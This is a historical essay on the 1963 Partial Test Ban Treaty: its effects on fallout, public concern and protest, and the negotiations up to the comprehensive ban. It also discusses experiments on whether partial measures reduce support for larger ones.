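The largest explosions caused most of the worldwide contamination. The CDC, the American public health agency, estimates that tests of more than a megaton produced over 90 per cent of the fission products from the big American, Soviet and British tests in the Pacific and the Soviet Union. Explosions of this size carried most of their debris into the stratosphere, where it stayed for around a year before coming down, so debris from the 1961–62 tests kept falling after the treaty took effect.

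Strontium-90 alarmed parents more than any other isotope because the body treats it like calcium and stores it in bone. In 1958, the Environmental Measurements Laboratory, an American government laboratory, began measuring how much of it was falling around the world. Less fell in 1987–90 than in any similar period since the measurements began. The total amount on the Earth's surface declined far more slowly, because the strontium already there had to decay, and half of any quantity remains after about 29 years. In the 1990 figures, that total reached a 27-year low, returning to roughly its level at the time of the treaty.

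Nuclear explosions had nearly doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere by the mid-1960s. The concentration then fell steadily as the oceans and living things absorbed the isotope. Carbon-14 has a half-life of more than 5,000 years, so very little of it has decayed, and it will go on giving very small doses to a very large number of people. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, names it among the isotopes that dominate the long-term collective dose. The present risk to any one person is tiny. Around 2000, fallout made up 0.2 per cent of the average background dose in Britain.

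Estimates of the harm are much less certain than the measurements. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by the National Cancer Institute and the CDC, which tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. This estimate covers tests that took place before the treaty, so it does not measure how many deaths the treaty prevented. That number would depend on how many bombs the three powers would otherwise have exploded in the air, and how large.

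France and China refused to sign the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. France had made only nine tests of any kind by the end of 1963, so at least 41 of its 50 atmospheric tests came later, as did all 23 of China's. By Atomic Archive's figures, the two countries' atmospheric tests released about 32 megatons, compared with 247 megatons for the Soviet Union's, so most of the treaty's benefit did not depend on every country joining. Both countries eventually moved their testing underground without joining. This is consistent with Kimball and Boese's view that the treaty established a global norm against atmospheric tests, though France and China may have had other reasons.

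The United Nations describes the fallout from a fully contained underground explosion as negligible, but an explosion that vents to the surface can release a great deal. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that gases and particles vented from American and Soviet underground tests sometimes crossed borders after 1963. These releases may have violated the treaty's rule on debris, but the two governments did not criticize each other publicly over them.

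### Feld's verdict

In 1975 the MIT physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". Boyer quotes this from Feld's article "The Charade of Piecemeal Arms Limitation".

The first half of the verdict holds up fairly well. *The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Békés 2018) goes further and calls the treaty the key one that solved a global environmental crisis. *Environmental Legacy of the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (Hamblin 2013) is more doubtful, chiefly because of the enormous burst of testing before the treaty. That burst would count heavily against the treaty if governments had rushed to test because they expected a ban. Some American planners may have rushed for that reason. But the Soviet government conducted 138 tests in 1961–62 while rejecting Western offers of an atmospheric ban, so the expectation of a ban is a poor explanation for the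 Soviet tests, which made up the larger share of the burst.

"Disaster" is harder to defend. The treaty did not reduce any country's arsenal, and the promises made to secure its ratification gave American weapons laboratories a strong claim to go on testing. But the missile build-up was already under way, and American underground testing did not rise sharply when the treaty came into force. Feld's contemporary Paul Doty reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* (1975), which credits the treaty with introducing the superpowers to "the practice of verified restraint". Neither superpower announced an atmospheric test after 1963, which supports Doty's view, although both could test underground instead.

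The treaty would deserve Feld's harsher judgement if it had blocked a later full ban, either by protecting the laboratories or by calming the public. The safeguards are evidence that it protected the laboratories.

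## Polls, protest records and experiments on public pressure

American concern about nuclear weapons fell steeply in the two years after the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Critics who say the treaty calmed the public argue that fallout had frightened people into demanding a test ban, and that when the treaty ended the fallout, demand for a full ban faded. It is hard to tell how much of the decline in concern the treaty caused, because the Cuban missile crisis had ended nine months before the signing and the war in Vietnam was about to grow much larger.

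### How far concern fell

Boyer reports that 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959. By 1965 the figure was 16 per cent, and the issue soon dropped off the list. American periodicals carried far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963, and novels and films on the subject became rare. The Student Peace Union, a campus group founded in 1959, had attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions. Only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

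Boyer cites two different publications for the two percentages, so they may come from different questions. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* gives the same pair but dates the second figure to 1964 rather than 1965. The year matters because the United States greatly escalated the war in Vietnam in February 1965. Vietnam may explain much of the fall in concern if the second figure is from 1965, but if it is from 1964, most of the fall came before the escalation.

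Questions that Gallup repeated in much the same words are a better guide. The figures in the table come from Smith (2003), *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*.

| Gallup question | Before the treaty | After the signing |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country: share of answers that were international | 61% (December 1962) | 28% (March 1964), 20% (June 1964), 55% (November 1965) |
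| Expect a world war within five years | 53% (September 1961), 24% (April 1963) | 34% (June 1965) |
| Think a peaceful settlement with Russia is possible | 61% (December 1962), 48% (June 1963) | 44% (August 1963), 47% (March 1964), 57% (November 1964) |

The first row shows a drop of 33 percentage points in the share of international answers between December 1962 and March 1964, but this is weaker support for the critics than it seems. Cuba alone accounted for about half of the drop, and concern about it had already faded by September 1963. Respondents also had to choose among problems, so as the civil rights movement gained attention, the share naming foreign affairs would have fallen even if nobody had become less worried about the bomb. By late 1965 international problems again made up more than half of the answers, presumably because of Vietnam.

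The treaty cannot explain the fall in the expectation of war, because most of it came before the treaty. By April 1963, four months before the signing, only 24 per cent of Americans expected a world war within five years. Two years after the treaty, more people expected one. Worry about war also did not depend closely on thinking it likely. In August 1959, the year of Boyer's 64 per cent figure, only 19 per cent expected a world war within five years.

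The third row is a rough test of whether the treaty gave people an exaggerated sense of progress. Newspapers greeted the treaty with near euphoria. Gallup polled people from 15 to 20 August 1963, starting less than two weeks after the signing, and found that slightly fewer thought a settlement with Russia was possible than in June. Optimism grew over the following year, but the treaty did not produce an immediate rise.

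None of these questions measured fear of fallout separately from fear of war, and pollsters often combined the two. Before and during the missile crisis, the University of Chicago's National Opinion Research Center asked people in small Illinois communities what had been on their minds in the past week. In the spring of 1962, after a huge series of Soviet atmospheric tests, only 28 per cent said they had thought about "the atomic bomb or fallout". The threat of war during the crisis had a much larger effect, raising the figure to 65 per cent.

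### Which causes belong to the treaty?

Boyer finds two popular explanations for the decline insufficient. One is "psychic numbing", the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for people deadening their feelings about a threat they cannot bear to face. The other is the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both were present throughout the 1950s and 1960s, so neither can explain why concern was high in 1960 and low in 1965.

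The treaty contributed to several of the causes Boyer prefers. Once testing had moved underground, atmospheric explosions no longer dominated the news, television had little to film, and the weapons came to seem unreal. The treaty also looked like progress, which made it easier to believe that the danger was shrinking. But Boyer is describing the whole period up to the late 1970s, and later agreements added to this impression, especially the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first strategic arms agreements of 1972. The treaty did not cause memories of Hiroshima to fade, and it was at most partly responsible for the government talking less about civil defence after 1963.

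The clearest sign of complacency comes from activists. Students for a Democratic Society, which became the largest radical student organisation of the decade, published a manifesto called *America and the New Era* soon after the governments announced the treaty. It cited the agreement as evidence that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war. The group concluded it could leave that task to the government's managers and concentrate on poverty at home and American intervention abroad.

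Yet these students had other reasons to move on. Many had already fallen out with the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, the most important American group campaigning for a test ban. In 1960 a senator accused SANE of harbouring communists, its leaders barred communists from membership, and its student branch broke away. The younger activists admired the sit-ins and marches of the civil rights movement and thought SANE's newspaper advertisements stodgy. When they organised in poor neighbourhoods, they found that residents cared more about garbage collection than the arms race.

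Two of Boyer's other causes had little to do with the treaty. Officials enthusiastically promoted civilian nuclear power in the 1960s, and he thinks its positive image offset the dark image of the bomb. The government also publicised the theory of deterrence, that large arsenals would keep the peace by making any attack suicidal. Both probably made it easier to live with nuclear weapons. But McNamara gave his best-known public account of deterrence in 1967, and most of the new power stations came later still, so these two causes cannot explain much of the decline in 1964.

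The Vietnam War better explains why interest stayed low than why it first fell. The Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the war escalated in February 1965. But some activists had turned to Vietnam even earlier. At the University of Wisconsin, a group founded in 1962 to oppose nuclear testing abruptly dropped the subject in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally against American involvement in the war. The Senate had approved the treaty only weeks before, so the treaty may have freed these students to take up another cause.

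By the second half of the 1960s, the Vietnam War dominated both public concern and SANE's agenda. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and non-proliferation shared the ninth item on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. In a 1969 Gallup poll that let people name two or three important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent the danger of nuclear war. SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name the same year.

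This weakens the charge that the treaty removed public pressure just before better seismology could have made that pressure effective. Without the treaty, reports of fallout would probably have kept nuclear testing in the news until monitoring improved in the late 1960s. But campaigners would still have had to compete for attention with the Vietnam War, in which Americans were dying, and many campaigners would have joined the protests against the war anyway.

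### The thaw with Moscow

Better relations between Washington and Moscow are another possible cause. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979) compared 160 poll results from 1947 to 1963 with daily scores for each side's hostile and conciliatory behaviour. Two other researchers had derived the scores from front-page stories in The New York Times, giving more weight to those with bigger headlines.

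Americans expected war more when there had been a lot of hostile behaviour in the previous two months. Soviet conciliation lowered their expectations only if it lasted for several months. When it had lasted only ten days, they were slightly more afraid of war, perhaps because they distrusted Soviet gestures. This suggests that a long thaw would have reassured many people, but that one signing ceremony in Moscow would not have. The Gallup answers on a settlement with Russia fit this pattern, since they had not improved two weeks after the signing but had by late 1964.

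The thaw is hard to treat as a fully separate cause, since the treaty was one of its main events. But fear of war had fallen by April 1963, when the test-ban talks were still deadlocked, so some of the thaw clearly came before the treaty.

Americans also came to expect a greater threat from China than from Russia. In 1961, 49 per cent thought Russia would be the greater threat to world peace by 1970, and 32 per cent chose China. By the end of 1964, 20 per cent chose Russia and 59 per cent chose China, which had just tested its first bomb and had refused to join the 1963 treaty. People who feared China most had less reason to press for a full ban negotiated with Moscow.

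A thaw need not reduce support for arms control, however. According to Boyer, opposition to testing before 1963 grew when US-Soviet relations improved and shrank when they worsened. Americans were apparently more willing to give up tests when they thought the Soviets might do the same. We should therefore expect the thaw to have made a full ban both less urgent and more acceptable. Pollsters almost stopped asking about world war after 1963, so Mueller could not extend the analysis into the years that matter most here.

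### The marches of 1964

Antinuclear marches grew after the test ban treaty came into force, which suggests that fallout was not the main reason people were protesting. The historian Lawrence Wittner's chapter *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013) puts attendance at about 200,000 people in thirteen countries at Easter 1962 and half a million in twenty countries by 1964. The average per country rose from roughly 15,000 to 25,000, so the growth did not come only from protest spreading to new places.

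These figures are crowd estimates, and without one for 1963 we cannot tell whether the movement had already passed its peak. Some fallout was also still coming down in 1964. Even so, the increase suggests that the treaty did not satisfy the protesters. Many of them wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not attempt. In polls in early 1963, supporters of abolition outnumbered opponents by 9 to 1 in Britain, 21 to 1 in West Germany and 96 to 1 in Italy.

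Within a few years the campaign had collapsed in most countries. *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013), a talk to Canadian disarmament groups, gives several reasons. Some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning. Others, along with much of the public, took the treaty and the thaw as signs that the nuclear crisis was over. Many joined the movement against the Vietnam War.

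Wittner and Boyer agree that the treaty contributed to the movement's decline, but they mainly emphasise evidence from different times. The American student movement was falling apart by the spring of 1964, while the international marches were still growing. Since the treaty ended fallout from superpower tests for everyone at once, this difference suggests local causes. One American student organisation is also a poor measure of a worldwide movement, especially when its members could join another movement they found more exciting.

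### Did people want a ban because of fallout?

Fallout drew press coverage to the test ban, but it may not have been the main reason Americans supported one. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), an MIT dissertation, reviewed more than 500 opinion surveys taken between 1938 and 1988. Americans rejected a testing halt by the United States alone but strongly supported an agreement that also bound the Soviet Union. Concern about fallout did not change either view because most people saw fallout as a future danger rather than a present one.

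The 1956 presidential election illustrates the distinction between a one-sided halt to testing and a mutual ban. The Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, campaigned for an end to large hydrogen-bomb tests. He stressed fallout and often failed to say that the Soviets would have to stop too. President Eisenhower, who had confidential polls, attacked the proposal as one-sided and unverified. Stevenson lost heavily, and Graham thinks the issue hurt him, even though most voters favoured a test ban with the Soviet Union.

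If Graham is right, ending fallout took away a good campaigning issue but not the main reason most people supported a ban. Support for a full ban could have stayed high while attention to it collapsed. Graham also finds that Americans were about half as likely to know or care about arms control talks as about nuclear weapons themselves, so the subject depended on campaigners and events to keep it in view. A fall in the number of people naming nuclear war as the top problem shows that attention fell, but it does not show that people had become content with underground testing.

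Graham and Wittner disagree about how much public attention influenced politicians. Wittner thinks that protest pushed reluctant governments into the 1958 moratorium and the 1963 treaty. There is good testimony for this from McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who later agreed with Seaborg that world opinion was the main reason for the treaty. In Graham's more cautious account, two years of public alarm about fallout after 1954 did not persuade Eisenhower to negotiate. When he changed his mind in 1957–58, opinion was one influence among several, including new advisers and the discovery that large bombs could be tested underground.

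Graham also finds that public opinion influenced the test-ban negotiations less than it influenced whether the subject reached the government's agenda or how ratification went. Continued pressure after 1963 might therefore have made presidents return to a full ban sooner and helped them find votes in the Senate. It would have done less to settle how many inspectors could visit the Soviet Union, and it could hardly have worked the same way on Soviet leaders, who did not face elections.

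### The freeze movement of the 1980s

Mass protest returned in the early 1980s, about fifteen years after it had faded. By then neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere for almost two decades. In the United States the protests centred on the "nuclear freeze", a proposal that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. That autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, and polls put support at 70 to 80 per cent. Wittner estimates that five million people worldwide joined antinuclear demonstrations in the autumn of 1983.

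So public pressure could build without fallout from weapons tests. Fear of radiation still played some part, because contamination from nuclear power stations had revived it in the late 1970s. But Wittner gives more weight to the Reagan administration's hostility to arms control and its loose talk of nuclear war. In Europe, people protested mainly against new missiles there. As in the Illinois interviews of 1962, the prospect of war seems to have moved people more than fallout did.

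The freeze campaign is also evidence that the partial treaty did not permanently end demand for wider limits, because freeze supporters wanted a full test ban and much more. But a movement that loses its audience for fifteen years may miss its best opportunity, and campaigners could not have planned this revival. It depended on the end of the Vietnam War, renewed hostility between the superpowers and a president whose language frightened people.

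Even very high public support did not produce a freeze, which fits poorly with Graham's argument that the political system does what the public wants when 70 to 79 per cent agree. The Reagan administration never accepted a freeze and instead offered more limited measures. One was the 1981 "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. According to Wittner, officials designed the offer to quieten protest and expected Moscow to refuse.

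The Reagan administration had made the proposal to relieve public pressure, but when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it several years later, officials found that they could not easily back out. The result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of missiles and committed the government to more than it had intended. Public pressure achieved less on nuclear testing. Gorbachev began a unilateral moratorium, which Wittner attributes to the advice of Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who led an international doctors' movement against nuclear war, but a full ban was still years away.

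### Experiments on small measures and large ones

Researchers can test whether learning about a small measure changes support for a larger one by telling only some people about the small measure and comparing the two groups. Historians cannot make this comparison for the 1963 treaty because they cannot observe what would have happened without it. Most of the relevant experiments concern climate policy.

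*Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking. They tested a small measure called a "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented, which in this case gave households renewable electricity unless they opted out. People who heard about the nudge were less likely to support a carbon tax, which would cut emissions far more but cost consumers money. The researchers attribute this to false hope that the problem could be solved cheaply. When they disclosed how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the effect disappeared and support for the nudge did not fall.

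Feeling that one has already acted can have a similar effect. *Household Behaviour Crowds Out Support for Climate Change Policy* (Werfel, 2017) describes a survey of more than 14,000 people in Japan. A randomly chosen group first reported what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. They were less likely than the others to support a higher carbon tax, and the difference was larger among those who had done more. Thinking about their own efforts apparently made government action seem less necessary.

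Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, studied voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies agree to limit their own pollution. Fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

The effect is not universal. *Moderating Spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that drawing attention to people's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. This was a related test, not an exact repetition of the other three. Together, the experiments make it plausible that a partial measure can make people complacent, depending on how they understand the measure.

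### From climate surveys to treaties

None of these experiments were about an international agreement or AI. A government can adopt a carbon tax alone, while a full test ban needed Soviet consent and the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The experiments also recorded what people said minutes after reading something, whereas the claim about 1963 concerns what millions of people did over several years, during which they heard about many other things.

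The experiments measure support, whereas the polls after 1963 mostly record attention. A voter might tell an interviewer that a full ban was a good idea and never think about it again. In the experiments, that voter would count as unaffected by the partial treaty, but a campaigner who needed people to attend meetings would disagree.

The test ban also differed from a nudge in what it accomplished. The nudge contributed a little to the same goal as the tax, while the treaty dealt with most of the fallout but did very little about the separate problem of the arms race. People who had wanted only to keep strontium out of their children's milk were right to see no reason to go on campaigning, and telling them more about the treaty's limits would not have brought them back. That remedy, which worked for Hagmann and colleagues, applies to people who believed that the treaty had greatly reduced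 the danger of war.

Those people could have learned otherwise from McNamara's Senate testimony. But the treaty came with a promise of further negotiations, and many people welcomed it as a first step. The climate experiments did not test the effect of such a promise. A promise might sustain public demand by giving campaigners something to hold governments to, or it might persuade supporters that officials were already dealing with the problem. The students' manifesto of 1963 is an example of the second response.

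The study of company programmes is probably the closest parallel because it included activists and officials. The US test-ban movement shrank partly because its most committed members left, and we have no good evidence that voters turned against a full ban. If a partial agreement mainly affects organisers, polls of the general public may miss most of the damage.

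## The negotiating record from 1963 to the 1996 comprehensive treaty

For fourteen years after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the three governments made little serious effort to negotiate a full ban. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history from the mid-1980s, attributes the delay to the treaty, which had reduced the pressure at home and abroad by ending atmospheric tests. But the same governments reached several other agreements in those years, and some writers credit the treaty with making them possible.

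### The thaw of 1963

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for reversing the arms race without waiting for formal negotiations. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side publicly announces a small conciliatory step as part of a deliberate policy, invites the other side to respond in some way, and then takes the step. If the other side responds, the next step can be riskier. If it does not, the first side still keeps taking small steps for a considerable time, varying them across science, trade, law and arms. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an Oregon magazine, reprints Osgood's rules along with passages from *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's study of what looked like a trial of the idea.

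In a speech on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed on a "hotline" between Washington and Moscow, though Soviet negotiators had already accepted the idea in April. The test ban followed in August, and in October both governments supported a UN resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. These steps required little sacrifice and did not limit either side's later choices.

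By the autumn the exchange had stalled because, Etzioni thought, it had worked too well. The Soviets were offering their own initiatives, and Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood. The administration worried about "hopes and expectations for more Soviet-American measures running too high", West Germany objected, and an election was coming.

Kennedy may not have been following Osgood's plan. The nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Sarah Bidgood, who studies arms control, found that Kennedy's papers list a copy sent by a man in Michigan. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the June speech. If Bundy was right, 1963 was a poor test of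 Osgood's theory, because it requires a long series of steps and Kennedy had planned only one.

Bunn also argues, in Russia Matters, that the thaw prepared the way for talks on a non-proliferation treaty and then on strategic arms. The order of events fits, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, did not begin until November 1969. I. F. Stone complained in The New York Review of Books that they could and should have begun in 1963. The test ban was a product of the thaw as well as a possible cause of later progress, so it is hard to say how much of that progress was due to the treaty. A full test ban was also a larger matter for both governments than a partial one, and the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, argues that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who reciprocates on small matters will be trustworthy on larger ones.

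### The non-proliferation treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 provides better evidence of momentum. It let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them. In return, the five agreed to share civilian nuclear technology and, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race. Its preamble recalls the 1963 promise to seek an end to all testing. According to the National Academies, most states without nuclear weapons saw continued testing as the symbol of this unequal bargain, and many considered the lack of serious talks on a full ban a breach of Article VI. They criticised the superpowers for this at the treaty's review conferences in 1975 and 1980.

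This demand predated the 1963 treaty. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, had called for an end to all testing in 1954, and the non-nuclear states would have had reason to ask for one in 1968 even without the treaty. The treaty added a written commitment by the superpowers that others could quote back to them. The non-proliferation treaty made this commitment more useful by bringing its members together every five years and requiring them to decide, after 25 years, whether to extend it. The non-nuclear states could not make the superpowers negotiate until that decision fell due in 1995 and gave them real leverage.

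### The 150-kiloton limit

When the superpowers returned to negotiating limits on nuclear testing in 1974, they chose another partial agreement. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the Soviet Union was pressing for a full ban at the time and the United States was resisting. In March the two foreign ministers agreed in principle to ban explosions above some size, and their delegations then wrote the treaty in five weeks.

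Both governments wanted something to sign at a summit in July. Timerbaev (2007), writing from the Soviet side in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that both needed an agreement to strengthen détente, the relaxation of tension between them. A second SALT treaty would not be ready in time, and President Nixon, weakened by the Watergate scandal, wanted to show that he was still in command of foreign policy. A high threshold avoided the old arguments over inspections and most of the opposition from the weapons laboratories.

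The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was to take effect on 31 March 1976, which left the two countries nearly two years for larger tests. They agreed to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and on past tests, to help each side estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. Because the negotiators accepted that estimates would still be uncertain and that a test might turn out larger than its designers expected, they agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations.

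The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions in civil engineering and was considering a canal that would divert northern rivers to the south. Because any such explosion could also serve as a weapon test, the two sides signed a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions in May 1976. It allowed groups of explosions totaling up to 1,500 kilotons, provided that no single explosion exceeded 150 kilotons. For the largest groups, it let observers from the other side bring instruments to the site. Supporters considered this access an important precedent because Moscow had refused even a single inspection in July 1963.

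Critics who wanted a full ban said that a limit this high was meaningless and that governments would find a threshold hard to remove once it was in a treaty. They also disliked giving peaceful explosions a legal status, especially since India had just used the term for its first nuclear test, in May 1974. Some supporters of testing objected that the threshold would gradually lead the United States to a full ban.

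Documents give some support to the charge that the treaty licensed testing. In June 1974 the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission asked for terms that would let the United States modernise its nuclear forces, certify the weapons it had already deployed and keep the resources its weapons programme needed (*DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban*, 1974). These terms closely resemble the promises the Joint Chiefs obtained in 1963. Ringdal (1987), writing for the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, finds that the threshold reduced the size of the explosions but not their number.

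Still, the 150-kiloton limit was a real constraint. By Ifft's count, the Soviet Union held at least 24 larger tests between 1972 and 1976, three of them above a megaton, and the United States held about a dozen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* notes that the limit stopped both countries from testing new designs at close to a megaton or more. Because Washington opposed a full ban in 1974, the threshold treaty probably did not displace one that year. Three years later the superpowers were negotiating a full ban, so the threshold had not become as permanent as the critics feared.

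### The talks of 1977–80

President Carter took office in January 1977 wanting a comprehensive ban, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, responded warmly. Britain joined the talks that October. *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard 2012), a history thesis based on declassified American files, reports that the delegations had agreed on 90 to 95 per cent of the text by the end of the year. Brezhnev had also announced a moratorium on peaceful nuclear explosions, which removed a major obstacle.

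The three governments settled most of the questions that had defeated them in 1963, as the table shows.

| Issue | Positions in early 1963 | Draft of 1977–80 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | United States: 7 compulsory visits a year; Soviet Union: 2 or 3 | No fixed number; a state could refuse a request if it explained why |
| Unmanned seismic stations in the Soviet Union | United States: 8 to 10; Soviet Union: 3 | 10 |
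| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Unresolved | Moratorium for the life of the treaty |

The United States largely accepted the Soviet approach to inspections. American officials had concluded that they had exaggerated the value of compulsory visits, since a government that had tested in secret would be most unlikely to let inspectors in, and its refusal would itself be evidence. That argument did not depend on better seismometers, so American negotiators could have made it in 1963. The change supports Gallagher's view that governments chose how much verification to demand, though better seismology must have made the choice easier.

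With the inspection problem nearly solved, American opponents of a ban put more emphasis on warhead reliability. The Energy Department, which ran the weapons laboratories, and the Joint Chiefs argued that the United States could not be sure its ageing warheads would work unless it kept testing them. They also still thought the Soviets might cheat. In May 1978 Carter tried to satisfy them by asking for a treaty of no more than five years instead of a permanent one. The negotiators eventually settled on about three years. Each American change forced Moscow to reconsider its own position, and Leonard concludes that this prevented the three countries from finishing the treaty in 1978.

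Carter was also trying to complete SALT II, a treaty limiting missiles and bombers, and needed the support of senior military officers to get it through the Senate. In the summer of 1978 he decided to delay the test ban until the Senate had ratified SALT II. The Senate never did, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and Carter suspended ratification. By then the test-ban talks were stuck on smaller matters, such as how many seismic stations Britain should host. The Soviets wanted ten, the same number as on their own territory, but the British thought a much smaller country needed fewer. The negotiators had not discussed how large an explosion had to be to count as a test.

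This was probably the best opportunity for a full ban between 1963 and the end of the Cold War, so it matters whether the 1963 treaty was part of the reason it was missed. The promises to the Joint Chiefs had protected the weapons laboratories, and fifteen years later those laboratories led the opposition to a full ban. But the military and the Atomic Energy Commission had already opposed a test ban in the 1950s. Without a treaty they would have gone on testing in the air as well as underground, and would have had just as much to defend in 1978. The partial treaty left their opposition in place, though a full ban in 1963 would probably have weakened it.

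The lack of public pressure is easier to connect to the 1963 test ban. Carter put off a comprehensive ban because he feared losing military support, and delay carried no comparable political risk. A campaign as large as the one against fallout might have changed that calculation. The Vietnam War had ended by then, so it explains the absence of such a campaign less well than it does for the late 1960s. However, more pressure for a test ban might not have helped Carter, who also needed 67 Senate votes for SALT II.

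### Reagan's refusal

The talks stopped after Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980, and his administration refused to resume them, although every earlier administration since Eisenhower's had at least favoured negotiating. In February 1982 Eugene Rostow, the head of the US arms control agency, said that a full ban remained a long-term goal but would not reduce the nuclear threat "under present circumstances". That December the UN General Assembly voted 111 to 1, with the United States casting the only vote against, for a resolution urging steps towards substantive negotiations on a test ban.

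The administration gave two kinds of reason. Some officials said the United States needed tests to develop, modernise and certify its warheads. Others said nobody could adequately verify a ban. Science for Peace's *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (1984) notes that two prominent geophysicists, Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, disagreed and thought on-site inspections were no longer necessary. Sykes had advised the American delegation in 1974. His argument was unlikely to persuade a government that wanted to keep testing, because better monitoring would not remove its stated need for tests.

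Verification of the threshold treaty became a separate issue. Both superpowers had said in 1976 that they would observe its 150-kiloton limit, but neither had ratified it, so they had never exchanged the test-site data they had promised. American officials began to claim that the Soviets were exceeding the limit. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, said that many people had hailed the treaty as the start of a process leading to a full ban, and argued that Soviet violations and weak verification had discredited it.

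The charge of Soviet cheating may have come largely from a mistake about geology. The main Soviet test site lay on harder rock than the one in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size sent out stronger seismic waves. British seismologists allowed for this better than the Americans did and arrived at lower estimates, which experts accepted as more accurate after years of argument. Ifft says we still don't know whether any Soviet test exceeded the limit. But the episode did damage, because suspicion about a partial agreement became an argument against a wider one. The damage might have been smaller if both sides had ratified the treaty and exchanged the data.

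In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, was pressing for a comprehensive ban. Reagan offered to negotiate step by step towards ending tests if the two countries first fixed the verification provisions of the threshold treaties, and Gorbachev agreed. Here a partial agreement served as a reason to postpone the full one, although Reagan would almost certainly have refused to negotiate a full ban anyway.

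The work that followed had some value of its own. Each side could now lower a cable into a hole near the other's explosion and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, to get a much better estimate of the yield. Soviet scientists tried this method in Nevada in August 1988, and Americans tried it in Kazakhstan in September. The threshold treaties finally entered into force on 11 December 1990. Less than two years of testing remained, so the superpowers hardly used the elaborate inspection rules.

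### Seismology without a treaty

Seismologists had found a way to work on verification while governments disagreed about a ban. Records of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976), the main multilateral forum for disarmament talks, show that Sweden formally proposed an expert group on monitoring a comprehensive ban that year. The committee approved the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July. The group could study and test methods for exchanging seismic data but could not negotiate a treaty, so governments opposed to a ban could take part without conceding anything.

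The group had met 32 times by August 1991, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), as the committee was by then called. It held three large trials. In 1984 national stations exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times of seismic waves. In 1991 they exchanged recordings of the waves themselves. In the third trial, which began full operation in January 1995, stations sent data continuously to an experimental international centre in the United States. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, drew lessons from that trial for the permanent monitoring system while diplomats in Geneva were still writing the treaty. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the diplomats had to take the group's work into account. Daley treats that work as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement, but warns that it took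 two decades and drew on existing arms-control institutions.

Private scientists also got closer to the Soviet test site than any foreign government had. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and that summer American seismologists began setting up the first of three stations in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometres of the main test site at Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had suspended testing, so at first there were no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. When testing resumed in February 1987, Soviet authorities made the seismologists switch off their instruments during each test. They could still measure how much the ground shook naturally and how well the rock carried seismic waves, which helped show how small an explosion outsiders could detect there.

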